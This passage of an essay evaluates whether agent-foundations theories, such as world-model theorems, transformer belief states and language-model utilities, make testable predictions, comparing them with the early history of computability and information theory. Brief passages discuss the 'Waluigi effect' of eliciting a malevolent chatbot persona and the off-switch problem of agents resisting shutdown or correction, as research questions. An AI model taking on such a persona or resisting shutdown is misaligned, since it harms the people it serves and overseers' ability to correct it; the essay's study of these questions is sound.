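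This limits one claim by Richens and colleagues, that even an agent with a high failure rate must have an arbitrarily accurate model if it can pursue sufficiently deep goals. An imperfect agent of the kind Lu and colleagues study can't keep its failure rate fixed as the depth grows. The proof itself still holds, because it fixes the depth in advance and uses only n of the many possible goals.

Lu and colleagues therefore ask what an agent must know about one transition at a time, such as the step in which it picks up a key. They construct goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition. If an agent fails at no more than a fraction δ of what is possible on them, the error for that transition is at most

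1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

For p = 0.5, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, the new bound is 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for the original. The advantage disappears for less reliable agents. With δ = 0.2, the new bound is 9.2 points and the original is 7.9.

The method also requires the examiner to know a transition's true probability, or have a very good estimate of it, to certify that the agent knows that transition. An examiner can meet this requirement in a simulator, but the method would not help with an agent that knows more about its surroundings than its examiners do, which is one of the cases that safety researchers worry about.

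Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two other restrictions of the original theorem, which covers only agents that see the whole state and never choose at random. Many trained agents see only part of their surroundings and choose actions at random, with some actions more likely than others. Cifuentes proves that such agents can't avoid learning about their environment by randomising, although an observer learns somewhat less from watching them. For p = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, the bound is 7.9 points for randomising agents, compared with 5.3 for the agents in the original theorem.

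All this makes the theorem apply to more systems, but it still concerns agents that accept many different goals. Many networks are trained on a single reward, and a policy that is good for one reward need not contain full information about the environment.

### Recovering a model from trained networks

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Richens is a co-author, so this is not an independent replication. But the agents are neural networks that were given no model of their environment.

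These networks learn Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent expects if it takes that action and then continues as usual, with later rewards counting less. Q-values obey a consistency rule called the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [ r(s′) + γV(s′) ]

Here r(s′) is the reward in the next state, V(s′) is the value of continuing from there, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts the Q-values until the equation holds for a given environment. Letcher and colleagues instead keep a trained network's Q-values fixed and adjust a candidate model of the environment until the equation holds, a procedure they call P-learning.

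The values for a single goal may not determine the model. In a maze with one exit and γ = 0.9, a value of 0.81 means that a cell is two steps from the exit. If two cells are both two steps away, we can't tell from the values which of them an action leads to. A second goal usually helps, since the two cells are unlikely to be equally far from that goal too. Letcher and colleagues prove how many goals are enough under various conditions. In a maze where moves have fixed effects, a single suitably varied reward function is enough. If moves have random effects, it takes about as many goals as there are states.

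One of Letcher and colleagues' test environments is Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained networks to move the fingertip to four positions and then extracted from them a model of how the arm moves. The networks' Q-values were rather inaccurate, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the error of the extracted model was only 0.00012. They then trained new controllers inside the extracted model, for goals the original networks had not been trained on. One goal was to reach a certain speed of rotation, although the original networks' rewards had depended only on position. On the real simulator, the new controllers did almost as well as the best possible ones.

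Networks that performed better also had more accurate models. Over a range of network sizes, the rank correlation between performance and model error was −0.98, where −1 would mean that the ranking by error exactly reverses the ranking by performance. A different result would have counted against the theory. But this result doesn't prove that good performance requires a good model, because Letcher and colleagues varied the depth and width of the networks, and larger networks may simply perform better and have more accurate models.

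It is also hard to tell how much of the extracted model comes from the network and how much from the extraction procedure. In a second environment, where a car has to climb out of a valley, Letcher and colleagues trained one agent on goals about position and another on goals about speed. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. They take this as a sign that agents with different goals can encode similar models. But the errors the models share could also come from the extraction procedure, which was the same for both. Running P-learning on networks with scrambled Q-values would show how much structure the procedure supplies by itself.

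The theory came before the experiments in this line of work, but its general conclusion was not a novel prediction. Richens and colleagues acknowledge mounting evidence, going back to 2022, that model-free systems learn implicit world models. The theorems added a way to extract the model and an expected relation between the model's accuracy and the agent's competence. The experimental results then went beyond what the theory guarantees. For environments like Reacher, the guarantees require infinitely many goals that cover every dimension of the state, but four goals about position were enough. Letcher and colleagues offer only an informal hypothesis to explain this.

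Existing tools would allow a stricter test. One could train a network without a built-in model, measure its failure rate on the either-or goals, calculate and publish the error bound, and only then extract the probabilities. Unlike P-learning, which needs the Q-values and the rewards, the test would need only the network's choices.

### Belief states inside transformers

A second line of work starts from computational mechanics, a theory of optimal prediction that physicists have developed since the 1980s. It is a theory of rational belief rather than choice. Its central idea is that an observer who wants to predict a sequence should track a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that generates it.

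Suppose a source repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, a 1, and the result of a coin flip. A reader who starts at a random point doesn't know where in the cycle she is. If she reads 1 and then 0, the 0 is equally likely to be the coin flip or the fixed 0, so the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If she reads 0, 0, 1 instead, the two zeros must be a coin flip followed by the fixed 0. The next symbol is then a coin flip, so it is again equally likely to be 0 or 1.

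Her guess about the next symbol is the same in both cases, but her beliefs differ. In the second case she is certain that the symbol after next will be 0, while in the first the chance is only one in four.

This matters for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, because they are trained to predict the next symbol. According to computational mechanics, a transformer should distinguish the two cases even though it could keep only what it needs for the next symbol and look back at the whole text for the one after. The theory also specifies how the transformer should represent the difference. Each belief is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and can be plotted as a point. With three hidden states the points lie in a triangle, and for some sources they form a fractal.

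Adam Shai and four co-authors tested this prediction in 2024, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from sources they had designed, calculated an ideal observer's beliefs, and looked for a linear map from the network's internal activity to those beliefs. For a source with three hidden states, the mapped activity reproduced the fractal that the beliefs form, and the match improved during training. For another source, the network's activity distinguished between beliefs that give the same prediction for the next symbol, and this information was spread over several layers.

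This comes closer to the standard for a novel prediction than the other two lines. Anyone can calculate the fractal without looking at a network, its shape is too peculiar to arise by luck, and someone who thinks of transformers as next-word guessers has no reason to expect it. The theory clearly led to the finding. But computational mechanics doesn't imply that a linear map should be enough. Shai and his co-authors took that part of the prediction from earlier work on the insides of neural networks.

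Later studies have extended the result. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, Paul Riechers, Daniel Filan and Shai examined how a transformer can arrive at such beliefs when its attention mechanism processes earlier symbols in parallel, rather than updating after each one as an ideal observer does. They derived a constrained form of updating from this parallel processing and found matching patterns in the network. In the same year Riechers, Thomas Elliott and Shai reported that networks also find compact representations for sources that no finite set of ordinary hidden states can describe. Riechers also co-authored the 2024 paper, so these results come largely from the people who made the original prediction.

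The main limitation is that the experimenters could calculate the ideal beliefs only because they had written the process that generated the data. Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary text, so nobody can calculate the ideal beliefs to compare a large language model against. The networks in these experiments also have no goals beyond prediction. The results are evidence for a formal account of belief, but they leave open whether the rest of a theory of agency applies to trained networks.

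### Whether language models have utilities

According to expected utility theory, a rational agent's preferences are consistent enough that one can describe them by assigning each outcome a number, called its utility. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked whether the same is true of language models' preferences.

They showed models pairs of outcomes and asked which one they preferred, repeating each question with the order reversed. Then they fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and some random variation σ(x)². The probability of preferring x to y is

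P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models gave answers that fitted this description better, and they were less likely to prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. If the answers were coin flips, a quarter of all triples would contain such a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues reported a rate below 1% for the largest models. They also calculated how a model trades one good against another, and reported that GPT-4o implicitly valued lives in some countries far above lives in others.

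That last finding drew the most attention and the most criticism. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), argue that such measurements depend heavily on how the questions are asked. The experiment forced the model to choose one of two options, but a model that is allowed to express indifference can look much more even-handed. If the measured exchange rate between lives changes with the answer format, it is at least partly a result of the questionnaire's design.

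Another objection is that a good fit may prove little. Representation theorems, such as the one Leonard Savage published in 1954, show that one can describe any sufficiently consistent chooser as maximising some utility. Richens and colleagues warn that one may even be able to assign a utility function and a world model to an agent that acts purely at random. They also write that current agents do not satisfy the classical rationality axioms, citing tests of language models. This is hard to reconcile with the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues report in *Utility Engineering*, unless that coherence is limited to the kinds of questions they asked.

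The trend came from the data and was not predicted by the theory. The axioms of expected utility, which date from the 1940s, define rational preferences but do not predict what preferences a text predictor will have. Some argue that capable agents will tend to satisfy the axioms because others can exploit agents with inconsistent preferences, but nobody used this argument to calculate how coherence should grow with the size of a language model. A rival explanation also fits the trend. Larger models give more consistent answers to almost any kind of question, and a model that has absorbed common human opinions about what is good or bad will rank outcomes fairly consistently.

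A better test would measure behaviour instead of stated preferences. Researchers could estimate a model's utilities from its answers, then publish a forecast of what it will do in a long task where it has to give up one outcome for another, before running the task. If the utilities predict its actions better than a simple summary of human opinion does, they would be more than a summary of its questionnaire answers.

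Some theorists doubt that a network is a single agent with a single utility function. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) treat a network as a coalition of subagents, each represented by a probability distribution over outcomes. They combine these distributions by raising each subagent's probabilities to a power that reflects its weight, multiplying them together, and rescaling the result. A subagent benefits if the outcomes it considers likely become more likely on average. Lee and colleagues prove that all subagents can benefit when there are three or more possible outcomes, but that with only two, no combination can benefit one subagent without harming another.

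The theory offers an explanation of the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a chatbot to play a benevolent character can make a malevolent counterpart easier to bring out. The observation came first, so explaining it is weak evidence. But the theory also makes a new prediction. In the model, bringing out the bad character and then suppressing it reduces misbehaviour more than reinforcing the good character alone, at least for small changes. Someone could test this by fine-tuning two copies of a network, one in each way. Few developers would think of bringing out the bad character first, so a successful test would be some evidence that the theory is fruitful.

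### The dispute over current models

Many researchers in agent foundations would not accept any of these experiments as a test of their work. Alex Altair, who leads Cifuentes's research group, Dovetail, explained why in a 2025 post also called *Agent Foundations*. His work consists of reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and he finds it hard to see how experiments would be relevant to it.

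He gives two main reasons. First, he wants to understand powerful agents, which don't exist yet and would be too dangerous to build for an experiment. He thinks he can't learn much about them from existing models, which don't show the phenomenon. Second, he believes he already has enough data. We know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms start out, and anyone who has lived among people for decades has seen plenty of agents. He thinks researchers don't yet understand what they already know, and he compares this to an unproved conjecture, whose truth already follows from the axioms.

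The longest reply came from a critic who calls himself an outsider to AI safety. He points out that humans and current AI models are both partly agentic systems available for study, and that the models are easy to question as often as one likes. If a theory of agency has no implications for either, he sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerous machine, which will probably resemble these systems more than a mathematical ideal. He also argues that data are missing. People are well described as agents in some respects and badly in others, and he would expect the field to find out which.

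Altair answered that critics had read too much into his words. He said that by "experiments" he meant things like training a network, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He doesn't yet have a theory that makes strong claims, so there is nothing to check, but once he has one, he will work out how to apply it. He told another commenter that he is trying to build a theory that can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

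With that clarification, the two sides are closer than they first appear, since both eventually want predictions about existing systems. But Altair's answer is in tension with his claim that existing models don't show the phenomenon. Even a mature theory of the phenomenon won't yield predictions about models that don't show it. So if the theory will eventually yield predictions about current models, they must already show the phenomenon to some degree, and early versions of the theory could make rough predictions about them now.

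The world-model theorem suggests treating agency as a matter of degree rather than dividing systems into agents and non-agents. An agent that handles goals of depth 401 must have a fairly accurate model, one that handles depth 21 may have a cruder model, and one that handles only goals that end with the next state needs no model. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound at depth 21 is 17 percentage points, which still gives a prediction, though a weak one. A theorist who thinks current networks fall short can say how far short they fall and what should change as they improve.

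Altair still has a good point about timing, since a researcher who is looking for the right definition of an agent may waste months testing one he would have dropped anyway. It would be unreasonable to demand experiments from someone who has no theorem yet. The four theories considered here are past that stage, so his defence does not apply to them.

One commenter offered an example of what critics were asking for. He says he predicted that language models, without extra training, would do reasonably well at approximating the universal distribution, an idealised and uncomputable method of prediction, and that they did. He calls the link to agent foundations very loose. The example also shows how hard the standard is to meet, since "reasonably well" doesn't specify what would have counted as failure.

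### What Dewey expected of a useful theory

Dewey raised a similar issue in the 2017 assessment that contains his argument from missing advocates. He expected that a theory useful for building safe AI systems would by then help predict, explain or fix something in existing systems. He knew of no convincing case in which the work on highly reliable agents had done so.

The demand for an explanation of a known failure, a prediction, or a fix is fairer than it may look, because any one of the three would have satisfied it. An explanation is the easiest to provide, since one can choose the failure and adjust the theory to suit it. A prediction is harder. A fix is the most useful to an engineer, but it can succeed for reasons unrelated to the theory. For example, Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This changed the model's answers,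 but one can retrain a model on approved answers without believing that it has a utility function.

Since 2017 researchers have met his demand in part. Those working on belief states predicted something in small transformers. The world-model theorems led to a method for recovering hidden knowledge from trained networks, which Letcher and colleagues hope others will develop into a tool for auditing such networks. Lu and colleagues come closest to practical use. In a maze with 625 cells, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the necessary steps were among those they had certified, but often got stuck in loops when they weren't. An engineer could use such a certificate to decide which tasks to give an agent. However, the maze agent again had an explicit model.

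None of this work depends on logical induction or the theory of program-reading agents, so it does not resolve Dewey's doubts about highly reliable agent design. It does weaken the general suspicion that no mathematical account of agents or beliefs can apply to trained networks.

### What success and failure would show

If a sharp prediction succeeds, the theory's definitions describe something that training produces. That is strong evidence that the theory is fruitful for explaining existing systems. It is weaker evidence that the theory will help engineers design safe ones, because the successes so far involve small networks in environments that the experimenters understood completely, and engineers most need help in situations they understand poorly. It is hardly evidence that the theory is valuable to mathematicians, who might find it uninteresting even if its predictions held for every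 network.

A failed test is harder to interpret. The network may not meet the theorem's conditions, the experimenters may have mistaken the wrong part of it for its belief or goal, or their extraction method may be too crude. On the numbers at the start of this section, failing the sharper test should lower the probability that a theory is fruitful from 20% to about 3%. But if bad measurement caused half of the failures of fruitful theories, some of those theories might pass with a better instrument. Researchers can guard against bad measurement by first trying the instrument on a system that they know has the property. The experiments on agents with built-in models provided this check for the world-model theorem, which may be the best reason for having run them.

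When a trained network lacks the property a theorem predicts, supporters can always blame the measurement or say the network was not an agent. Blaming the measurement once is reasonable if they say what a better one would find. But if they explain away every failure in these ways, the theorem is still true but nobody has found anything to which it applies.

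## Computability and information theory, which paid off within years

Defenders of agent foundations compare it with two formal theories that succeeded early. In *Agent Foundations*, Altair likens his work to the study of computation, and a commenter adds information theory as another success of mathematical and philosophical thinking. Each theory had an important theorem within about two years of being first stated, though eminent people doubted both at the start.

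### The decision problem

In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a method that decides whether any given formula of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is the logic of "and", "not", "every" and "some", and can express most mathematical axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), Hilbert and Ackermann called this the main problem of mathematical logic and expected someone to find the method.

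Proving a negative answer meant showing that no method would ever work, which required an exact definition of a method. People needed this definition before anyone had written it. A positive answer would have required no new theory, because whoever found a method could have written it down for others to check.

In 1936 Alonzo Church, a logician at Princeton, published a definition of the functions that anyone can calculate by following fixed rules. He proposed that these are the λ-definable functions, whose values can be obtained by a certain process of repeated substitution. He also showed that no set of fixed rules solves the decision problem. A few months later Alan Turing independently published the same answer. Turing's definition used an imaginary machine with finitely many internal states that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. Its current state and the symbol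 it is reading determine what it does next.

The central argument is short and is easiest to follow when stated for computer programs, though Church's version is about formulas of his calculus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and the Church-Turing Thesis* outlines his version.

1. Number all the programs that take a whole number as input.
2. Suppose some method could tell us, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever output a number.
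3. We could then calculate the following function E. If program n never outputs a number on input n, E(n) is 1. Otherwise E(n) is the program's output plus 1.
4. Since we can calculate E, some program computes it, say program k. On input k, this program would have to output one more than it does. So there is no such method.

A formula of first-order logic can describe what a program does, so a method for solving the decision problem would also tell us which programs output a number. No method can do that, so no method can solve the decision problem either.

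Step 4 assumes that a program can compute whatever we can calculate by fixed rules, an assumption now called the Church–Turing thesis. If some method existed that no program could imitate, the argument would not rule it out. The answer to Hilbert's question therefore depended on whether the definition of computability was correct.

Turing's paper also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it. Hilbert had not asked for anything like this, but almost every modern computer follows the same basic outline.

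### Gödel's objection

Church's definition came out of a failed project. Zach recounts in *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory* that between 1929 and 1931 Church developed a new system of logic that he hoped would serve as a foundation for mathematics. In 1934 his former students Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser showed that the system was inconsistent. The λ-calculus is what remains of it without the logical axioms. Someone who judged Church's theory by its original aim would have rejected it about a year before its greatest success.

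Kleene had meanwhile discovered that the surviving part could define more functions than anyone expected. Church had almost convinced himself that "subtract one" was not λ-definable, but Kleene found a definition in 1932 while at the dentist's (Chen 2026, *Varieties of confluence arguments, part 1*). After that, every calculable function the group tried was λ-definable, and Church began to suspect that all calculable functions were. *Step by Recursive Step* (2014) dates Church's thesis to February or March 1934, more than a year before he made it public.

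Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, was visiting Princeton that year and called the proposal "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Church replied that if Gödel suggested any definition that seemed even partly satisfactory, Church would prove that λ-definability covered it. In his lectures that spring, Gödel defined the general recursive functions, whose values one derives from a set of equations, but he doubted that this definition was broad enough. Church and Kleene proved that the general recursive functions are exactly the λ-definable functions, but this did not persuade Gödel either.

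He changed his mind when he saw Turing's analysis. Turing had started from what a person does when calculating by rote, which in 1936 was the job of people called computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the features he considered essential. A human computer can distinguish only finitely many symbols and see only a limited number of squares on the paper at once. Her next step depends on those symbols and on which of finitely many states of mind she is in. Turing argued that a machine can carry out any work with these features. For readers who doubted that a machine's state could stand in for a state of mind, he showed that a written note of instructions could replace the state of mind.

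Gödel later called Turing's analysis correct "beyond any doubt". It was more convincing than Church's definition because a sceptic could examine each assumption separately. The logician Robin Gandy, for example, complained that Turing had moved too quickly from a two-dimensional sheet of paper to a one-dimensional tape.

Gödel also used the theory. In 1931 he had proved that a particular system of axioms could not settle every question about whole numbers. With Turing's definition, he extended this result to every consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. This is about as strong as early adoption can be, because Gödel had rejected the previous version of the theory and now relied on the new one for his own best-known theorem.

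### When independent definitions agree

While preparing his paper for publication, Turing learned of Church's proposal and proved that his definition and Church's pick out the same functions. Emil Post, working in New York, published another definition in 1936 and correctly predicted that it would turn out to be equivalent. Later definitions that look quite different also turned out to be equivalent. Kleene took this as a strong indication that this class of functions is fundamental.

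Agreement of this kind is a separate test of fruitfulness. Anyone who formalises an everyday notion makes many arbitrary choices. If several people make different choices and still pick out the same things, the result probably doesn't depend on those choices. Researchers can also apply this test early, since logicians knew within about a year of Turing's paper that the main definitions of computability agreed.

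The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error, since all the definitions of computability could be wrong in the same way. One natural definition had already turned out to be too narrow. The primitive recursive functions, which Thoralf Skolem introduced in 1923, are roughly those that a program can compute if the number of times it repeats each step is always set before the repetition begins. They include almost every function in ordinary arithmetic. But in 1928 Ackermann described a function that anyone can calculate by fixed rules and that is not primitive recursive. If someone had written Skolem's definition in three different notations in 1925, all three versions would have defined the same class of functions, and that class would have been too narrow.

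The definitions of the 1930s were also not completely independent. Church, Kleene and Gödel discussed theirs with each other at Princeton, and Church was looking for equivalences. Turing's definition is better evidence because he developed it before he knew of Church's.

Even perfect agreement between definitions does not make a concept fruitful. We can define a constant function as one whose graph is a horizontal line, as one whose derivative is zero everywhere, or as one that satisfies the Hölder condition with an exponent above 1. These definitions agree completely, but constant functions are still uninteresting. Chen intends to treat agreement separately as evidence of correctness, of fruitfulness and of robustness, and the case for robustness seems the strongest. If several definitions agree, a theory's theorems will still hold when one definition replaces another. This is useful for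 a young theory because its definitions are likely to change.

### Whether definitions of agency agree

The best case of separate formal approaches to agency agreeing is expected utility theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived it from axioms about choices between lotteries with known probabilities, and Leonard Savage later derived it from axioms about choices whose outcomes have no given probabilities. Both derivations assume an agent with unlimited computing time whose preferences satisfy similar consistency conditions, so their agreement is less surprising than the agreement among definitions of computability.

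It also fails when other people predict what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one should expect after learning that one has chosen it. Taking only the closed box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, while taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it brings about. The contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more.

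Definitions of calculation also disagreed before 1934, but once Ackermann produced his function, everyone could see that Skolem's class was too narrow. By contrast, philosophers have known about Newcomb's problem since 1969 and still disagree about which theory gives the wrong answer. They may have two different notions of rational choice in mind, in which case no single definition will satisfy everyone.

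The more recent theories have no better support from independent definitions that agree. Richens and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's definition of a model, and the 2017 restatement of logical induction is only a variation on the original definition. It would be much stronger evidence if someone who had never thought about betting markets defined sensible mathematical belief and arrived at the same class of reasoners, but no such result seems to exist.

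### Shannon's theory of communication

Claude Shannon worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company. He opens *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) by saying that new ways of encoding signals, which need more bandwidth but tolerate more noise, had increased interest in a general theory. Two other Bell engineers, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, had laid the groundwork in the 1920s.

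Shannon measured the uncertainty of a source by its entropy. If the possible symbols have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time,

H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

This means we can record a long series of flips with about 469 binary digits per thousand flips, and no code can do better on average. To save digits, we give short codes to common results. For example, we could encode the flips in pairs and write 0 for two heads, 10 for heads then tails, 110 for tails then heads and 111 for two tails. A pair then takes 1.29 digits on average, or 645 per thousand flips. The best code for groups of three needs 533. In 1952 David Huffman, then a student at MIT, found a simple procedure to construct the best code of this kind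 for any list of probabilities. Common image and file formats still use it.

Shannon's most surprising theorem shows that we can make errors extremely rare on a noisy line without cutting the transmission rate to almost nothing. Engineers generally assumed that this was impossible, and repeating digits seems to confirm it. Suppose a line flips each binary digit with a probability of 10%. If we send every digit three times and let the receiver take the majority, the error rate falls to 2.8%, but we send only a third as much. Sending every digit five times cuts the error rate to 0.9% and the speed to a fifth.

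Shannon showed that they were wrong. This line has a capacity of 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 message digits per transmitted digit, and at any rate below that, some code makes errors as rare as we like. Shannon proved this by choosing the code at random.

1. Let the code words have N digits each. To send messages at rate R, we need 2^(RN) code words, and we pick each of them by flipping fair coins.
2. The noise will change about a tenth of the digits. There are roughly 2^(0.469N) ways for it to do this, so the receiver has about that many candidates for what we sent.
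3. There are 2^N strings in all, so a given wrong code word is among the candidates with a probability of about 2^(0.469N) / 2^N = 2^(−0.531N).
4. The probability that any wrong code word is among them is therefore at most about 2^(RN) × 2^(−0.531N) = 2^(−(0.531 − R)N). If R is below 0.531, this shrinks towards zero as N grows.

Since a random code works well on average, at least one good code must exist. However, the receiver may have to compare what arrives with every code word. With 1,000 digits per word and a rate of one half, there are 2^500 code words, more than 10^150. Shannon's proof was no more practical than the existence proof for logical inductors, but it came with a number, the channel's capacity, that engineers could calculate for their own lines.

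### Doob's criticism

The probability theorist Joseph Doob reviewed the paper in 1949. He summarised the results accurately, then called the discussion "suggestive throughout, rather than mathematical" and added that it was not always clear whether Shannon's "mathematical intentions are honorable". The American Mathematical Society's *Happy Birthday, Claude Shannon* (2016) reprints the review.

He had some reason to complain, because Shannon had only sketched several proofs and left some conditions vague. Other mathematicians soon filled the gaps, and Shannon's main theorems all held up. Brockway McMillan gave a rigorous treatment of sources in 1953, Amiel Feinstein published a rigorous proof of the noisy-channel theorem in 1954, and a few years later Aleksandr Khinchin presented the theory in a form that satisfied mathematicians.

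Doob was still unimpressed ten years after his review. In *Editorial*, Doob (1959) describes himself as an outsider struck by how few theoretical results there are. He finds it even more extraordinary that work on rigorous foundations seemed to have no effect on the applications. The year before, the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov had used entropy to settle an open question in pure mathematics, though anyone who counted theorems in 1959 might still have agreed with Doob. The question was whether a rule that stays the same over time can turn an endless sequence of coin flips into an endless sequence of rolls of a three-sided die, and back again. Kolmogorov showed that such a rule would preserve entropy. A fair coin has 1 bit per flip and a fair three-sided die has 1.58 bits per roll, so no such rule exists.

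Gödel's objection to Church was more serious than Doob's to Shannon. If a theorem is true, someone can usually repair the proof later. But if Church's definition had left out some methods of calculation, a flawless proof would not have answered Hilbert's question. In 2016, the reviewers of MIRI's work raised both kinds of objection. They pointed out gaps in the proofs about late outcomes, like the ones Doob found. They also doubted whether the results mattered for safe AI. This objection was closer to Gödel's, and MIRI had no counterpart to Turing's analysis to answer it.

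### The bandwagon

In 1948 only a small group of communications engineers understood how important information theory was, according to *Building a Bandwagon*, a chapter of a biography of Shannon. Another chapter, *TMI*, describes the long article that introduced the theory to readers of *Fortune* magazine in December 1953. By then researchers in many other fields had begun to borrow Shannon's terms.

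In *The Bandwagon*, Shannon (1956) tried to slow the spread of information theory into other fields. He listed applications to biology, psychology, linguistics, physics, economics and the theory of organisation, and warned that the theory was no panacea even for communications engineers. Noll, in *Claude E. Shannon*, quotes his remark that it had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". Founders seldom say this about their own theories, and Shannon gained nothing by it, so his opinion deserves more weight than a founder's praise would.

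The number of people using the theory's vocabulary was therefore misleading at both dates. It was far too low in 1948, and by 1956 it included many who had borrowed little more than the word "information". Some of the borrowing was sound. In 1952 the British psychologist William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever lamp lit up, and found that their reaction time grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Going from two lamps to four adds about as much time as going from four to eight, since each doubling adds 1 bit. Hick knew the probabilities, so he could calculate the entropy and compare it with the reaction times he measured, whereas an economist who spoke loosely of the information in a market had no entropy to calculate and no measurement to compare it with.

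### Fast by one measure and slow by another

Researchers outside logic also began using the theory of computation early. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts compared their mathematical model of nerve cells with Turing's machines. In 1947 Post and the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov independently used the theory to prove that no general method can solve Axel Thue's 1914 problem about rewriting strings of symbols.

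| Milestone | Computability | Information theory |
|---|---|---|
| First statement | 1934 (Church's thesis, in conversation) | 1948 |
| First major theorem | 1936 (no method solves the decision problem) | 1948 (noisy-channel theorem) |
| Early use by outsiders | 1943 (McCulloch and Pitts) | 1952 (Hick) |
| Early engineering payoff | 1948 (first stored-program computer) | 1952 (Huffman's codes) |
| Practical codes near Shannon's limit | – | 1993 |

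The date of computability theory's first engineering use is debatable. In 1945 Turing designed a computer that stored its program in memory, and a machine of this type first ran in Manchester in 1948. But engineers also had practical reasons to store programs this way, and historians disagree about how much his 1936 paper influenced the early designers.

How long information theory took to pay off depends on what one counts as a payoff. Huffman's codes came four years after Shannon's 1948 paper. Spacecraft were using error-correcting codes by the end of the 1960s, but these fell well short of the limit Shannon had proved. Robert Gallager had invented codes in 1960 that can come very close to that limit, but they required too much computation for the computers of the time, and most engineers forgot about them. Practical codes came close to the limit in 1993, 45 years after Shannon's paper,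 when Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented their turbo codes, which needed only about 17% more power than the theoretical minimum. David MacKay and Radford Neal then rediscovered Gallager's codes and found that they did similarly well.

Engineers didn't have to wait that long to know that the theory was useful. For a line with bandwidth W, signal power P and noise power N, Shannon's formula for the capacity in bits per second is

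C = W log₂(1 + P/N).

A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise has a capacity of about 30,000 bits per second. A widely used modem of 1962 sent 300 bits per second, and by 1994 the fastest standard modems sent 28,800. Throughout those decades, engineers could calculate how much improvement was still possible and decide whether a better code was worth the effort.

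### What made early judgement possible

Someone in 1937 could see that the theory of computation was valuable because it had answered a question Hilbert posed in 1928. Shannon started with a vaguer question, how engineers should trade bandwidth against noise, and turned it into the question of how fast one can send messages with almost no errors. His theory had the advantage of giving a number as the answer. Computability theory gives a yes-or-no answer, but mathematicians could apply it to other problems, such as Thue's.

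Both theories also had people waiting for them. Many of the best logicians had worked on the decision problem, and a telephone company can make money from every extra call it fits on a line. Logicians and telephone companies already wanted what the theories delivered, so they noticed quickly when it arrived. Two successes can't prove that such conditions guarantee an early payoff, but the conditions do explain why the payoff was so easy to recognise here.

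The off-switch problem is the closest thing theories of agency have to Hilbert's question. If an agent can be both useful and indifferent to being switched off, building one would settle the question. If it can't, proving this will require a definition of "agent", just as the negative answer to Hilbert required a definition of "method". But Hilbert and Ackermann had left only that one word undefined, while the off-switch problem needs definitions of "agent", "useful" and "indifferent", and two people who chose different definitions might both claim to have solved it. The world-model theorem also addressed an existing question, raised by Brooks's argument against internal models, but that question was less precise than Hilbert's, since Brooks and the theorem may both be right.

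Of the four theories, only the world-model theorems already provide a number in Shannon's sense, the bound on the error of an agent's model. The theory of program-reading agents could provide one if somebody worked out how long the programs must search for proofs before they cooperate. Logical induction provides no comparable number because its criterion concerns only the long run.

Companies that train AI systems would like to use a theory of agency to learn what goals those systems will pursue and whether they will accept correction. But their questions are about particular trained networks, and most of the theorems are about ideal reasoners or programs that search for proofs. A Bell engineer in 1948 could put the bandwidth and noise of his own line into Shannon's formula, but an engineer today who wants to apply the power-seeking theorems doesn't know what to enter for the goals that training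 tends to produce.

Altair compares what we know about agents with what people in Charles Babbage's time knew about calculating machines, which he thinks was enough to develop the theory of computation. But he also says the field is still working out which mathematical objects to study, which would put it where Church was before 1934. His critic replies that computation may be an exception, and that many other intuitive ideas have proved hard to define neatly.

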